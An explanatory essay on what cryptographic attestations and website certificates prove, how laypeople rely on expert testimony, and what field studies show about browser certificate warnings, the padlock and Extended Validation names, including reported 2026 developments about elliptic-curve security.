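# Cryptographic attestations that laypeople cannot check

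## What a cryptographic attestation proves and what a layperson takes on trust

A cryptographic attestation is a statement signed with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has been altered since. Web browsers check such statements every time they open a secure page, and phones check them before installing an app. Some camera makers, cloud providers and AI companies now issue them for photographs, rented computers and the output of AI models. The person who relies on the result is usually a layperson, who lacks the training to check the attestation or to judge those who do.

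The essay *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care* describes an attestation as stronger than a bare claim but weaker than a guarantee. When a browser sends a website text identifying the device as an iPhone, it is only making a claim, because any program can send the same text. A signature gives the recipient a reason to believe the statement, but the strength of that reason depends on how well the signer protects the key and whether the recipient understands what the statement covers. The essay uses three roles from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards. The attester produces the evidence, the verifier checks and interprets it, and the relying party decides what to do. Laypeople are nearly always relying parties, and their software or a company does the verification for them.

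### From a hash to a transparency log

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, its hash. SHA-256, a common one, outputs 256 bits. The same file always yields the same hash, and changing one comma yields a completely different one. Some files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but finding such a pair should take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer can make. An attestation can therefore identify a file by its hash.

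A digital signature needs a pair of keys, which a program generates together. The signer keeps the secret key *sk* and publishes the public key *pk*. To sign a message *m*, the signer's program computes the hash H(*m*) and combines it with the secret key to produce the signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)). The recipient's program runs Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), *s*), which returns yes or no. The scheme is secure if nobody without *sk* can feasibly compute a signature that passes verification for a message the signer never signed.

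Elliptic-curve signatures, one of the most common kinds, are secure only if computing the secret key from the public key is infeasible. The secret key is a number *k*. The public key is a point *Q* on a curve, found by adding together *k* copies of a fixed starting point *G*, so that *Q* = *kG*. Computing *Q* from *k* is quick, but computing *k* from *Q* on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps by the best published method, and nobody has proved that there is no faster one.

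The recipient still has to find out whose public key it is. A certificate authority vouches for this by signing a certificate, a short file with a name, a public key and an expiry date. Checking the certificate requires the authority's own public key, which may come in another certificate signed by a higher authority, and so on. The chain ends at a root of trust, a key that the maker of the browser or operating system has built in and that the software accepts without further proof. Few users have ever looked at the list of these keys. Hadan, Serrano and colleagues (2019) observe in *Making IoT Worthy of Human Trust* that the user only appears to make the final decision to trust a certificate, because anyone who clicks a link in a standard browser already trusts the browser's code.

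If a thief steals a key, the authority can revoke the certificate, which means declaring it invalid before it expires. The old signature still passes the mathematical test, so the checking software must look up the revocation separately and have a rule for when the lookup fails. If the software proceeds anyway, an attacker who can block the lookup can defeat the revocation. If it stops, one broken server can lock everyone out.

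A transparency log is a public, append-only record of signed statements that helps expose an authority that signs things it should not. The operator typically hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats this until a single top hash remains, which the operator signs. Altering any entry alters the top hash. The operator can prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries by supplying about 30 hashes, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. Another short proof shows that today's log only adds to yesterday's. The log does not stop an authority from signing a false certificate, and the rightful owner of the name on the certificate finds out only if somebody is watching the log. Watchers must also compare top hashes with one another, in case the operator shows different logs to different people.

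### From signed statement to belief

Suppose someone sends tap water to a laboratory and gets back a digitally signed report showing a low lead level. Their document viewer hashes the report, verifies the signature, traces the laboratory's certificate to a trusted root, checks whether the certificate has been revoked, and shows a green tick. They conclude that the water is safe to drink.

The attestation proves only that whoever holds this key, which a certificate authority has tied to the laboratory's name, signed exactly this file. A reader can infer from this that the water is safe only if all of the following are true.

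| What must hold | Does the mathematics cover it? | How it could fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can forge a signature without the key | Yes, on an unproved assumption | A researcher finds a faster attack |
| The key is secret | No | A thief copies it from the laboratory's server |
| The signer is honest | No | The laboratory invents the figure, or the authority certifies an impostor |
| The checking software is correct | No | The viewer skips a step and accepts any signature |
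| The display is genuine | No | A forger draws a green tick on the page itself |
| The attested claim supports the inferred claim | No | The water has little lead in it and plenty of bacteria |

Newer techniques let the mathematics prove somewhat more. In remote attestation, protected hardware signs a report of which code it loaded. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. Neither technique helps with the last two rows of the table.

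Real certificates have failed in most of these ways. Hadan and colleagues sort the failures into wrong facts, flawed cryptography, subverted checking software and users who misread the meaning, and they argue that even the mathematical failures tend to become organisational ones. After researchers demonstrated effective attacks on SHA-1, an older hash function, browser makers and certificate authorities agreed to reject any certificate signed with it after 1 January 2016. Two authorities, WoSign and StartCom, quietly offered customers backdated SHA-1 certificates. The signatures still verified, because a signature can be valid even when the date it covers is false. By September 2017 the newest version of Chrome rejected all certificates from both companies. Hadan and colleagues also cite a software failure, the "goto fail" bug of 2014, in which one accidentally repeated line of code made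 programs accept connections they should have refused.

The last row concerns laypeople. The same researchers asked people to describe a "security certificate" in the context of the internet, or else to write "don't know". They report 822 participants, most of them recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the sample does not represent any national population. "Don't know" accounted for 422 answers. Another 77 said that the website is morally, legally or ethically upstanding, and 55 that it is generally safe. Seventy mentioned confirmation of identity, which is partly right. Two people gave the answer the researchers ranked as most accurate, that the certificate goes with the domain name. In many of the wrong answers, people credited the certificate with more than it attests, which matters more than most people's inability to define one. One technologist interviewed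 for the paper said that nobody can infer the intentions of whoever runs a domain from a matching certificate.

### Trust, trustworthiness and the word of experts

In the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill disputed the common complaint that society needs more trust. She distinguished trust, which people place or withhold, from the trustworthiness of those they place it in, which she later described as honesty, competence and reliability. It is a mistake to trust a crook or to refuse to trust an honest and competent doctor. On this view, the aim should be well-placed trust, which requires evidence of trustworthiness that people can assess.

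In the water example, trust and trustworthiness can change independently. If the laboratory switches to a stronger signature scheme, its reports become harder to forge, but the householder sees the same green tick and trusts them as much as before. If the viewer's designers make the tick twice as large, the householder may well trust the reports more, even though they are no more trustworthy.

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that it can be rational to believe something without being able to check it. He opened with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. As Almassi (2007) notes in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Hardwig could imagine gathering the evidence for some of these beliefs, but not for all of them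 with one lifetime and one intellect. In his view, if A has good reason to think that B has good reason to believe something, then A has good reason to believe it too, even without any of B's evidence. Otherwise, most of what educated people believe would be irrational. Experts also rely on evidence they don't have. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it alone.

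That moves the difficulty to A's reasons for relying on B, and it becomes acute when B and C disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between rival experts, and considers five kinds of evidence:

- **The arguments each side gives.** A novice who cannot follow the technical premises may still notice which expert answers objections and which one dodges them.
- **Agreement from further experts.** Numbers count only so far as those experts reached their views independently. A hundred disciples add nothing to the word of their guru.
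- **Appraisals by people who can judge expertise.** Goldman includes academic degrees and professional accreditation here.
- **Interests and biases** that might bend an expert's testimony.
- **Track records.** Goldman thinks these especially promising, because some expert predictions become checkable by anyone. A layperson cannot calculate an eclipse but can see whether it happens.

One objection is that using this evidence well takes some expertise of its own. A novice has to know which accreditations are worth having, or which experts trained in the same school. Track records are a further difficulty in cryptography. Anyone can see a published break, but twenty years without one is consistent both with a sound scheme and with one that somebody has secretly broken.

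### The mathematics on expert word

The layperson therefore relies on testimony even for the first row of the table, the one the mathematics covers. Two episodes from late 2026 show how such testimony can improve and how it can run out.

In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves. Some of them are behind the certificates that secure much of the web, as the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda noted in 2023. The main ones have the form *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*, where the number *b* comes from hashing another number, the "seed". Hashing prevents a designer from picking *b* directly, but the designer could still try seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, supplied the seeds and, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), gave no explanation with them. The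 best story anyone had was that an NSA mathematician, Jerry Solinas, had hashed a joke sentence about deserving a raise and later forgotten the wording.

In October 2026, the AI company's researchers found that the seeds were actually the output of an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the solution, describes rewriting the procedure independently and getting the published seeds. The seed for P-256, the most widely used of the curves, is the 1,842nd candidate after a clock reading of 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997.

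This matters because the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a technique in 2017 that the NSA could have used to steer towards a small class of weak curves, if it had about 2⁷⁰ seeds to choose from. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or about 2²⁶. Even with a free choice among the first 16 usable candidates for each second, the NSA would have had only about 2³⁰ seeds, a trillion times too few. The allowance of 16 is included because about half of the valid seeds the procedure yields never appeared in the standard, and Valsorda found no good explanation for their absence.

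In O'Neill's terms, the week brought better evidence that the curves were trustworthy but did not make them more so. According to Valsorda, practitioners had no serious concerns beforehand, and the suspicion was mostly among non-specialists. Robinson (2026), writing in *A Good Day for Cryptography* for the non-profit behind the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, thought that this kind of doubt still erodes trust. The non-profit received the $36,864 bounty, the sort of interest Goldman would want a novice to notice. Few laypeople can rerun the program, but they can learn that someone other than the discoverer did and published the code. Valsorda now recommended the NIST curves over their main rival, Curve25519.

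Less than seven weeks later, the same engineer told people to stop using both. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of sensitive government systems to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. The advisory did not explain what had gone wrong. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the agency's list of algorithms to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves of either family were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". This is consistent with the October conclusion, because the seeds had settled only whether somebody planted a weakness in particular curves, not whether curves of that size are hard to attack at all.

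Three days after the advisory, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in part of the cryptography that internet security depends on. The flaws are in the mathematics, not in any software, so they "have always existed". The companies judge that the public faces no immediate threat and that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and they are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. They name no algorithm and are withholding their methods.

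Outsiders faced Goldman's problem of deciding which experts to believe. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected the experts' conflicting statements. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, the other widely used method in web encryption, were affected. Valsorda read the advisory and thought RSA might work as a stopgap. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the situation. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was "broken", but added that cryptographers define the word differently from most people. They may call a system broken if an attack beats its design strength, even if hardly anybody could afford to run the attack.

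Goldman's five kinds of evidence give a novice little help here. A patient reader can follow Valsorda's public argument, but it is about the wording of an advisory. Prince and Schneier seem to agree about elliptic curves, though their information may come from the same few briefings, in which case they count as one source. NIST would be the natural appraiser, but its short statement names no algorithms, and those who know the details are, as Soghoian understands it, sworn to secrecy. Many cryptographers distrust the NSA, and the two companies are reporting on their own models. That leaves track records. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves appeal to these when they write that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", but the affected systems had survived every publicly known attempt. In early December 2026, most professional cryptographers were in the same position as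 laypeople.

Trust in an attestation can therefore go wrong well before the green tick appears or well after it. Four questions help to find where, and they are simple to answer for the water report.

1. **What is attested?** That the holder of a certain key signed a certain file.
2. **Who checks?** The document viewer, against a list of roots that its maker chose.
3. **What does the layperson see?** A green tick.
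4. **What does the layperson conclude?** That the water is safe to drink.

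## Browser warnings about website certificates

When someone opens an address that begins with "https", the browser sets up an encrypted connection with the website's server. Encryption alone does not keep eavesdroppers out, because whoever runs a café's Wi-Fi could pose as a customer's bank, agree on an encryption key with the browser and read everything the customer sends. The server therefore has to present a certificate, which the browser checks before loading any of the page.

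*Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) describes the main checks a browser makes. The browser tries to build a chain from the server's certificate to a root of trust. It also checks that the certificate names the domain the user asked for, and that the date on the computer's clock falls within the certificate's validity period. If a check fails, the browser shows a full-page warning instead of the website, usually with a way to continue.

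A failed certificate check means only that the browser cannot confirm whose server it has reached. An attacker may have intercepted the connection, or the site's owner may have forgotten to renew the certificate, and the browser usually cannot tell which.

### Where the warnings come from

Most warnings have nothing to do with attackers. Acer and colleagues analysed 361 million error reports that Chrome users had volunteered between April 2016 and March 2017. For each report, their software looked up whether Google's web crawler had met the same error on the same site in the previous 30 days. If it had, they blamed the site. If not, they looked for signs of trouble on the user's device or network. They could assign a cause to 62.8% of the reports, and these divided almost equally between faulty sites and faults on the user's side. The mix depended heavily on the device:

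| Cause | Share of reports, Windows | Share of reports, Android |
|---|---|---|
| The device's clock is wrong | 33.5% | 8.5% |
| The site leaves out a middle link of the chain | 1.3% | 35.8% |
| The certificate names a different domain | 11.7% | 9.8% |
| The site's chain ends at no trusted root | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| The site's certificate has expired or is not yet valid | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| The device lacks the root certificate of a school's or employer's web filter | 6.6% | 1.2% |
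| A Wi-Fi login page intercepts the connection | 0.9% | 2.1% |

A computer whose clock is stuck in March will reject a certificate issued in April because, by that clock, the certificate is not yet valid. The Android figure for missing links is so high because Android, unlike Windows, could not fetch the missing certificate by itself. A hotel network causes an error when it answers a request for a news site with its own login page, whose certificate names a different domain. Such login pages account for at most 5.5% of reports on any of the four systems in the data, less than their reputation suggests. However, they also tend to block the error report, so the true share is probably higher.

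Governments ran 65 of the 100 sites that produced the most reports of server errors. Acer and colleagues found this alarming because it trains people to click through warnings on sites where they pay their taxes. They could not tell from their data how many warnings were caused by real attacks, since an attacker who intercepts a connection can also block the report.

### How many people turn back

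Early evidence came from laboratory experiments such as *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009), which showed 100 participants certificate warnings while they looked up information online. (Researchers call these SSL warnings, after an older name for the protocol behind HTTPS.) According to the summary in *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), 90% of participants ignored the warning on a bank's website in Firefox 2, 90% in Internet Explorer 7 and 55% in Firefox 3, which made it harder to continue past the warning. On a university library's site, the figures were 95%, 100% and 60%. When another team repeated the experiment, more than 40% of its participants said the laboratory had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task.

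Akhawe and Felt measured how people responded to browser warnings at home and at work. They used statistics that consenting users' browsers send to the browser makers, covering over 25 million warnings of several kinds in May and June 2013. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's certificate warnings but only 33.0% of Firefox's. The Firefox figure is less reliable because it is based on 10,976 warnings seen by people testing a pre-release version, compared with 16.7 million for Chrome.

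Part of the gap comes from how the browsers count. Suppose someone turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. Firefox remembers the exception after the first visit, so it records two warnings and a click-through rate of 50%. Chrome at that time warned on every visit and would have recorded 90% for the same behaviour. Chrome also did not let users bypass warnings on a built-in list of important sites, including Google and PayPal, so its figure leaves out sites where people may be most careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 points.

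Akhawe and Felt's data also suggest that some users look at a warning before clicking through it. Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer but 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Expertise doesn't seem to make people more likely to heed warnings. Users of the nightly test versions, whom Akhawe and Felt take to be more technically skilled, clicked through more often in both browsers. They may have been better at recognising false alarms, or just more confident.

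Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, randomly assigned Chrome users to one of seven warning pages to measure how much the design mattered. They recorded 130,754 warnings over ten days in August 2013. Users clicked through 67.9% of the standard warnings. Adding a drawing of a policeman, a criminal or a traffic light, in the hope that a stern face would make users comply, changed the rate by at most 1.4 percentage points. A copy of Firefox's page lowered it to 56.1%. Removing that page's picture of a guard made little difference, and 98% of users who made the first of its two clicks also made the second. After allowing for an additional pop-up in the real Firefox, the researchers attributed a third to a half of the gap in click-through rates between the browsers to design, but they could only guess which part of the design was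 responsible.

### The attempt to make people understand

The following year Google's researchers redesigned the warning from scratch. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, wanted users to understand the warning if possible and to obey it if not. They set out three things that an informed user would know:

- **The source of the threat.** The suspected attacker sits somewhere on the network between the user and the website. The user should ask how far to trust the airport Wi-Fi, and whether the website is honest is beside the point.
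- **The data at risk.** An attacker could read or alter the user's data on that website, including data already stored there. Files on the user's computer and accounts elsewhere are not at stake.
- **The chance of a false alarm.** Banks and email providers rarely make mistakes with their certificates, so a warning on their sites deserves more alarm than one on a hobby forum.

People in earlier studies had understood much less. Some thought the warnings were about viruses, cookies or software updates. In one set of interviews, six non-experts thought it safe to ignore a warning on a bank's site because banks have good security, which is the opposite of the third point.

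The old Chrome page told users that the server "presented a certificate issued by an entity that is not trusted" by their operating system. The new one was headed "Your connection is not private" and warned that attackers might be trying to steal information from the site, such as passwords, messages or credit cards. Felt and colleagues scored each browser's text with the SMOG formula, which estimates the school grade a reader needs. They then tested comprehension with 7,537 survey responses from US internet users, who each answered a question to get into a website that normally charged for access. All the warnings appeared in the same plain layout, so only the words differed.

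The question about the source of the threat was what might happen if you ignored the error while checking your email. The choices were that your computer might get malware or that a hacker might read your email, which is the correct answer.

| Warning text | Reading grade | Correct answers on the source of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome 37 (new) | 6.6 | 49.2% |
| Safari 7 | 8.0 | 35.9% |
| Firefox 31 | 8.7 | 39.3% |
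| Internet Explorer 11 | 10.5 | 39.3% |
| Chrome 36 (old) | 11.0 | 37.7% |

People did best with the new text, but they had only two options and did no better than chance. The older texts seem to have misled people.

The new text made no significant difference to how well people understood which data was at risk. When the warning concerned Bank of America's site, 18% of readers correctly chose bank statements, while 65% chose "all of the above", which included the documents on their own computer. On false alarms, people rated a hacker as more likely to see their bank balance than their choice of films, whichever text they read. Felt and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign, but it is a weak one because anyone who thinks hackers care more about money than films would answer the same way.

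"Improving SSL Warnings: Comprehension and Adherence" (2015) concludes that its redesigned warning failed to make users understand the threat, and blames conflicting advice. Guidelines tell designers to make warnings brief and non-technical but also specific and complete, and one short paragraph cannot be all of these.

### Opinionated design

To encourage people to turn back, the new page used what Felt and colleagues call "opinionated design", meaning visual cues that promote the choice the designer recommends. The button for returning to safety was bright blue, while the link for continuing to the site was plain grey and hidden until the user clicked "Advanced".

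For a month in the summer of 2014, the researchers showed different versions of the warning to users of pre-release Chrome. The old page had an adherence rate of 30.9%. With the new words in the old layout it was 32.1%, and with the new words in the new layout 58.3%. Adding a yellow background to the new page, which they had expected to help, lowered the rate to 53.3%. The new words alone made almost no difference, but they may have helped in combination with the new layout, since no group saw that layout with the old words. Felt's slides for a talk, also called *Improving SSL warnings*, concluded that "Opinionated design works where text fails". When Google released the new page to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty is unlikely to explain the rise.

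One objection is that this design gets users to obey warnings without understanding them. The blue button steers users just as strongly during a false alarm as during an attack. People who follow it learn nothing they could use in another browser, and they would presumably follow it even if the designer had used it to highlight the wrong choice. Felt and colleagues share some of this concern. They write that they want to convince users, not confuse or trick them, and acknowledge that they could not directly measure how many people gave up in frustration or switched browsers.

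Still, it is hard to see what else would work on people who decide how to respond to half of Chrome's certificate warnings within 2.1 seconds. Even a user who understood everything often could not tell an attack from a poorly maintained server. In O'Neill's terms, someone who presses the blue button is trusting the browser's maker, and whether that trust is well placed depends on how good the advice is, which can be partly calculated.

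### If one warning in 10,000 marks an attack

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody knows the true rate of attacks. Suppose a browser catches every attack and raises a false alarm on only 1% of visits that aren't under attack. If one visit in a million is under attack, a million visits produce about 10,000 false alarms and one real one, so each warning has only about a 0.01% chance of being right.

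Suppose 10,000 people each see a warning, only one of the warnings marks an attack, and turning back takes two minutes. If everyone heeds the warning, 9,999 people waste a total of 333 hours, worth about $5,000 at $15 an hour, and one person escapes an attack. Heeding every warning is therefore worthwhile only if the average attack does more than $5,000 of damage. The theft of a card number probably does less than that if the bank refunds the charges, but no amount of money would compensate a dissident whose messages reached the secret police.

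Raising adherence does not reduce the time lost per attack averted if people cannot tell real warnings from false ones. If adherence rises from 37% to 62%, another 2,500 people turn back. Together they lose 83 hours, and there is a one-in-four chance that the victim is among them, so the time lost is still 333 hours for each attack averted.

Removing half of the false alarms would halve the time people lose by heeding warnings, but better judgement about which warnings to heed could save more. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 warnings are on banking and email sites, and the attack is among them because those sites have something worth stealing. People who heed only those 500 warnings lose less than 17 hours and still avert the attack. So the comprehension that Felt and colleagues failed to achieve would have been useful even if people had not heeded more warnings overall.

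### Is it rational to ignore the advice?

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made a similar calculation before any of the field studies. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), he argues that users weigh effort against benefit, if only implicitly, and that most security advice takes more effort than it is worth, because everyone has to follow it all the time, while the benefit is at most the harm that a few victims would have suffered. He rejects both the view that users are lazy and the view that they need more education.

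In Herley's example, an attack hits 1% of users a year and takes ten hours of each victim's time. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes more time than this to follow does more harm than the attack, even if it works perfectly. Users lose even less when banks refund stolen money, as large American banks generally did. Herley wrote that, as far as he could determine, "100% of all certificate errors seen by users are false positives". If so, heeding the warnings had no benefit. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Rational Ignorance* (2009) welcomed Herley's paper as a favour to the whole security field.

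Herley's budget is hard to meet even for a rare event. According to Felt and colleagues, most Chrome users in 2014 saw at most one certificate warning a month. At two minutes each, twelve a year would take 24 minutes, four times the allowance in his example.

The claim that there are no real attacks now looks wrong. Felt and colleagues list warnings that Syrians saw when their telecom ministry allegedly attacked connections to Facebook, and others that alerted people in China to attacks on Google and GitHub. A bank cannot refund the harm in such cases, and an average over all users hides it. These cases do not justify the advice to heed warnings for a shopper in Ohio, but a browser shows the same page to that shopper and to someone facing such an attack, and it cannot detect which of them is in danger.

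Another reply is that people do heed warnings that are usually correct. Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked through only 7% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings, nearly all of which were correct. They cite this as evidence against the stereotype of the oblivious user. The finding also fits Herley's theory fairly well, but the malware and phishing warnings looked different from the certificate warnings, so accuracy may not fully explain why users heeded them.

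Herley's calculation also leaves out a benefit. The 2013 field test treated turning back as the desired response even to false alarms, partly because a site that loses visitors has a reason to fix its certificate. Everyone gains if it does, but the people who turned back gave up their time without being asked.

Acer and colleagues seem to have taken the most constructive approach. They accept that false alarms make users less attentive, but want to reserve warnings for attacks. They worked to remove the causes of false alarms and replaced some general warnings with pages that tell the user what to fix. They expected four such changes to replace about a quarter of Chrome's certificate warnings. Their approach is close to what Herley asked for, because it puts the work on browser makers instead of users.

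### Chrome's warnings in 2026

Browsers long showed a full-page warning for a site with an expired certificate, but only a small "Not Secure" label in the address bar for a plain HTTP site, which has no certificate at all. Chrome has now closed much of this gap. In October 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (2026) that Chrome asks all users by default before it makes an insecure connection. They explain that people can miss the label, and that it appears only after the data have already gone over the network. When an insecure address immediately redirects to a secure one, the label never appears, though an attacker could have used that moment to send the user somewhere else.

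*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) set out the plan for Chrome to ask users before opening a site without HTTPS. In 2015, when only 30% to 45% of page visits in Chrome used HTTPS, users would have seen this prompt too often to tolerate it. The share reached 95% to 99% around 2020 and then stalled. Warning on every remaining insecure visit would still have bothered most users regularly, so the designers made exceptions. Chrome does not ask again about a site that the user visits regularly. By default, it also does not warn about private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, because no certificate authority can certify an address that millions of households share. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Users can turn the setting off.

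Thompson and colleagues report how often the prompt appears but not how many people turn back. The 61% adherence rate for certificate warnings dates from the winter of 2014–15, so it is a poor guide to behaviour in 2026. The base-rate problem also applies to the new prompt, since most visits to HTTP sites are not under attack either.

Another wave of certificate warnings may arrive in spring 2027. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published within days of the NSA's advisory on post-quantum cryptography, describes the planned change. From 15 March 2027, Google plans for Chrome to stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on the P-256 curve and to show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate depends on one. Anyone who could compute such an authority's secret key could forge a certificate for any domain, and the change would make Chrome reject the forgery.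 Chrome would also reject the genuine certificate of an honest site that had missed the deadline, and visitors could not tell this from an attack unless the warning explained the cause.

Websites also have their own P-256 keys, which Google only urges them to replace. An attacker who computed a site's secret key could impersonate the site using its genuine certificate, and the browser would show no warning.

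## The padlock and the company name in the address bar

For decades, browsers showed a padlock beside the address when a website's certificate passed every check, and for some sites they also showed a company's name. Both indicated something true about the certificate, but many people took them to mean more.

### Two kinds of certificate

Most websites use a domain-validated (DV) certificate. The certificate authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking the applicant to add a particular entry to the domain's public records. Software can do this automatically, and Let's Encrypt issues DV certificates for free.

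For an Extended Validation (EV) certificate, introduced in 2007, the authority's employees also confirm that the organisation behind the domain is legally registered and in good standing, that its address and telephone number are real, and that the person placing the order is entitled to do so. The PKI Consortium's *Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?* (2019), a statement from the certificate industry, gives two examples. The DV certificate for whoami.com identifies the owner only as "whoami.com", while Bank of America's EV certificate gives the company's full name, Delaware registration number and location in Chicago.

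| Browser | Display for a DV certificate | Display for an EV certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome and Firefox on computers, until 2019 | Padlock and address | Padlock, company name, country code and address |
| Safari, until 2018 | Padlock and address | Company name in green, in place of the address |
| Safari, from 2018 | Padlock and address | Padlock and address, with the address in green |

Neither kind of certificate shows that a business is honest. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) notes that EV is not intended to show that the certificate's holder is law-abiding, trustworthy or safe.

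### Phishing sites with padlocks

A phishing site imitates a real one to collect passwords or card numbers. The phishing site's owner can easily get a DV certificate because they control the site's domain. In 2019 the FBI told the public not to trust a website just because it had a lock icon.

The security company Zscaler reported in its *ThreatLabz 2026 Phishing and Initial Access Report* (2026) that 95.2% of the phishing attempts it blocked in 2025 came over encrypted connections. This figure counts traffic, so a busy phishing site weighs more than a quiet one. In *PhiShark2026*, Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026) counted individual scans instead. Between April and August 2026, they obtained certificate data for 95.4% of 33,387 scans of phishing pages and 98.6% of scans of ordinary sites. They did not report how many certificates were valid, so these figures only approximate the share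 of sites with a padlock.

If the approximation is good, the padlock is almost no help in telling whether a site is fake. If someone thinks a site has a 1% chance of being a phishing site, seeing a padlock should lower that to 0.97%. A missing padlock would be more informative and should raise it to about 3%, although some of the gaps in the data are probably failed scans. Specialists who examine certificates in more detail have no easy test either. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (2026) notes that no single certificate feature reliably separates phishing domains from harmless ones.

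### The other Stripe, Inc

EV certificates were supposed to help here, since a criminal posing as a bank could not pass the checks in the bank's name. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The payments firm of that name is incorporated in Delaware, and each US state keeps its own company register. The certificate authority Comodo then issued an EV certificate to the Kentucky company. *Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bramus, 2018) quotes Carroll as saying that he paid $100 for the company and $77 for the certificate, and that the work took less than an hour.

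Browsers displayed the company name for Carroll's site much as they did for the payments firm's. In Safari the name hid the address, so Carroll pointed out that an attacker would not need a convincing domain. CyberScoop's *It's easy to fake Extended Validation certificates, research shows* reported that it was unclear whether any criminals were using the trick.

Everything in the certificate was true, so it was hard to decide what to do about it. Comodo revoked it in March 2018. In April another authority, GoDaddy, issued a new one to the same company and soon revoked that too. Hardeman (2018) started the argument that followed on Mozilla's public mailing list with *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*. Hardeman called the new certificate "technically not a mis-issuance" and thought that this was the problem.

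Industry rules require an authority to revoke a certificate if its information is "inaccurate or misleading". Wayne Thayer of Mozilla therefore thought the authorities had done what the rules required. Eric Mill, another participant, replied that the name correctly described Carroll's company and asked why the payments firm deserved it more. Hardeman answered that an accurate statement can still mislead, because people who see "Stripe" expect the Stripe they have paid through before.

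They agreed about the attested claim and disagreed about whether a certificate authority is responsible for the inferred one. If it is, the authority has to judge which company the public has in mind. Ryan Sleevi, also on the list, warned that a small firm could then lose its certificate when a more popular firm with the same name wanted it. Comodo eventually decided its revocation had been a mistake. In Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate* (2018), the company apologised to Carroll, who had made "no known attempts to deceive" with the certificate.

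### What happened when Chrome hid the name

Carroll's trick would fool only people who look at the company name. Thompson's team at Google tested whether anyone did by hiding it. From 15 to 28 January 2019, a random 1% of users of Chrome's standard version saw only a padlock on sites with EV certificates. A control group of another 1% saw the company name as usual, and each group included millions of users. If people relied on the name, some of those who no longer saw it should have left the site or hesitated to enter their details.

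| Behaviour on EV sites | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to EV sites, as a share of all page visits | 6.18% | 6.18% |
| Visits that ended when the user closed the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Visits that ended with the back or forward button | 3.61% | 3.61% |
| Visits that ended with a reload | 0.96% | 0.96% |
| Forms submitted, relative to visits | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Downloads started, relative to visits | 3.77% | 3.44% |
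| Suggestions of a saved payment card that the user accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Site-information panel opened, relative to visits | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. Time spent on the page did not differ significantly either. The panel opens when the user clicks the padlock or the company name. Thompson and colleagues suggest that people either hit the larger target by accident or were curious about the name. Few did anything once the panel was open.

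The groups were large enough that finding no difference is informative. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in submitted forms runs from 0.30 percentage points fewer to 0.37 more. If a careful minority refused to fill in forms without seeing the company name, they probably accounted for fewer than one form in a hundred.

Thompson and colleagues also ran 60 tests on the 20 most popular EV sites, and one site still showed a difference after they corrected for the number of tests. Users visited it 18.6 times on average with the company name in the address bar and 14.3 times without it, a drop of 23%. They call the effect small relative to the variation between users, and they could not adjust this measure for how much people browsed overall.

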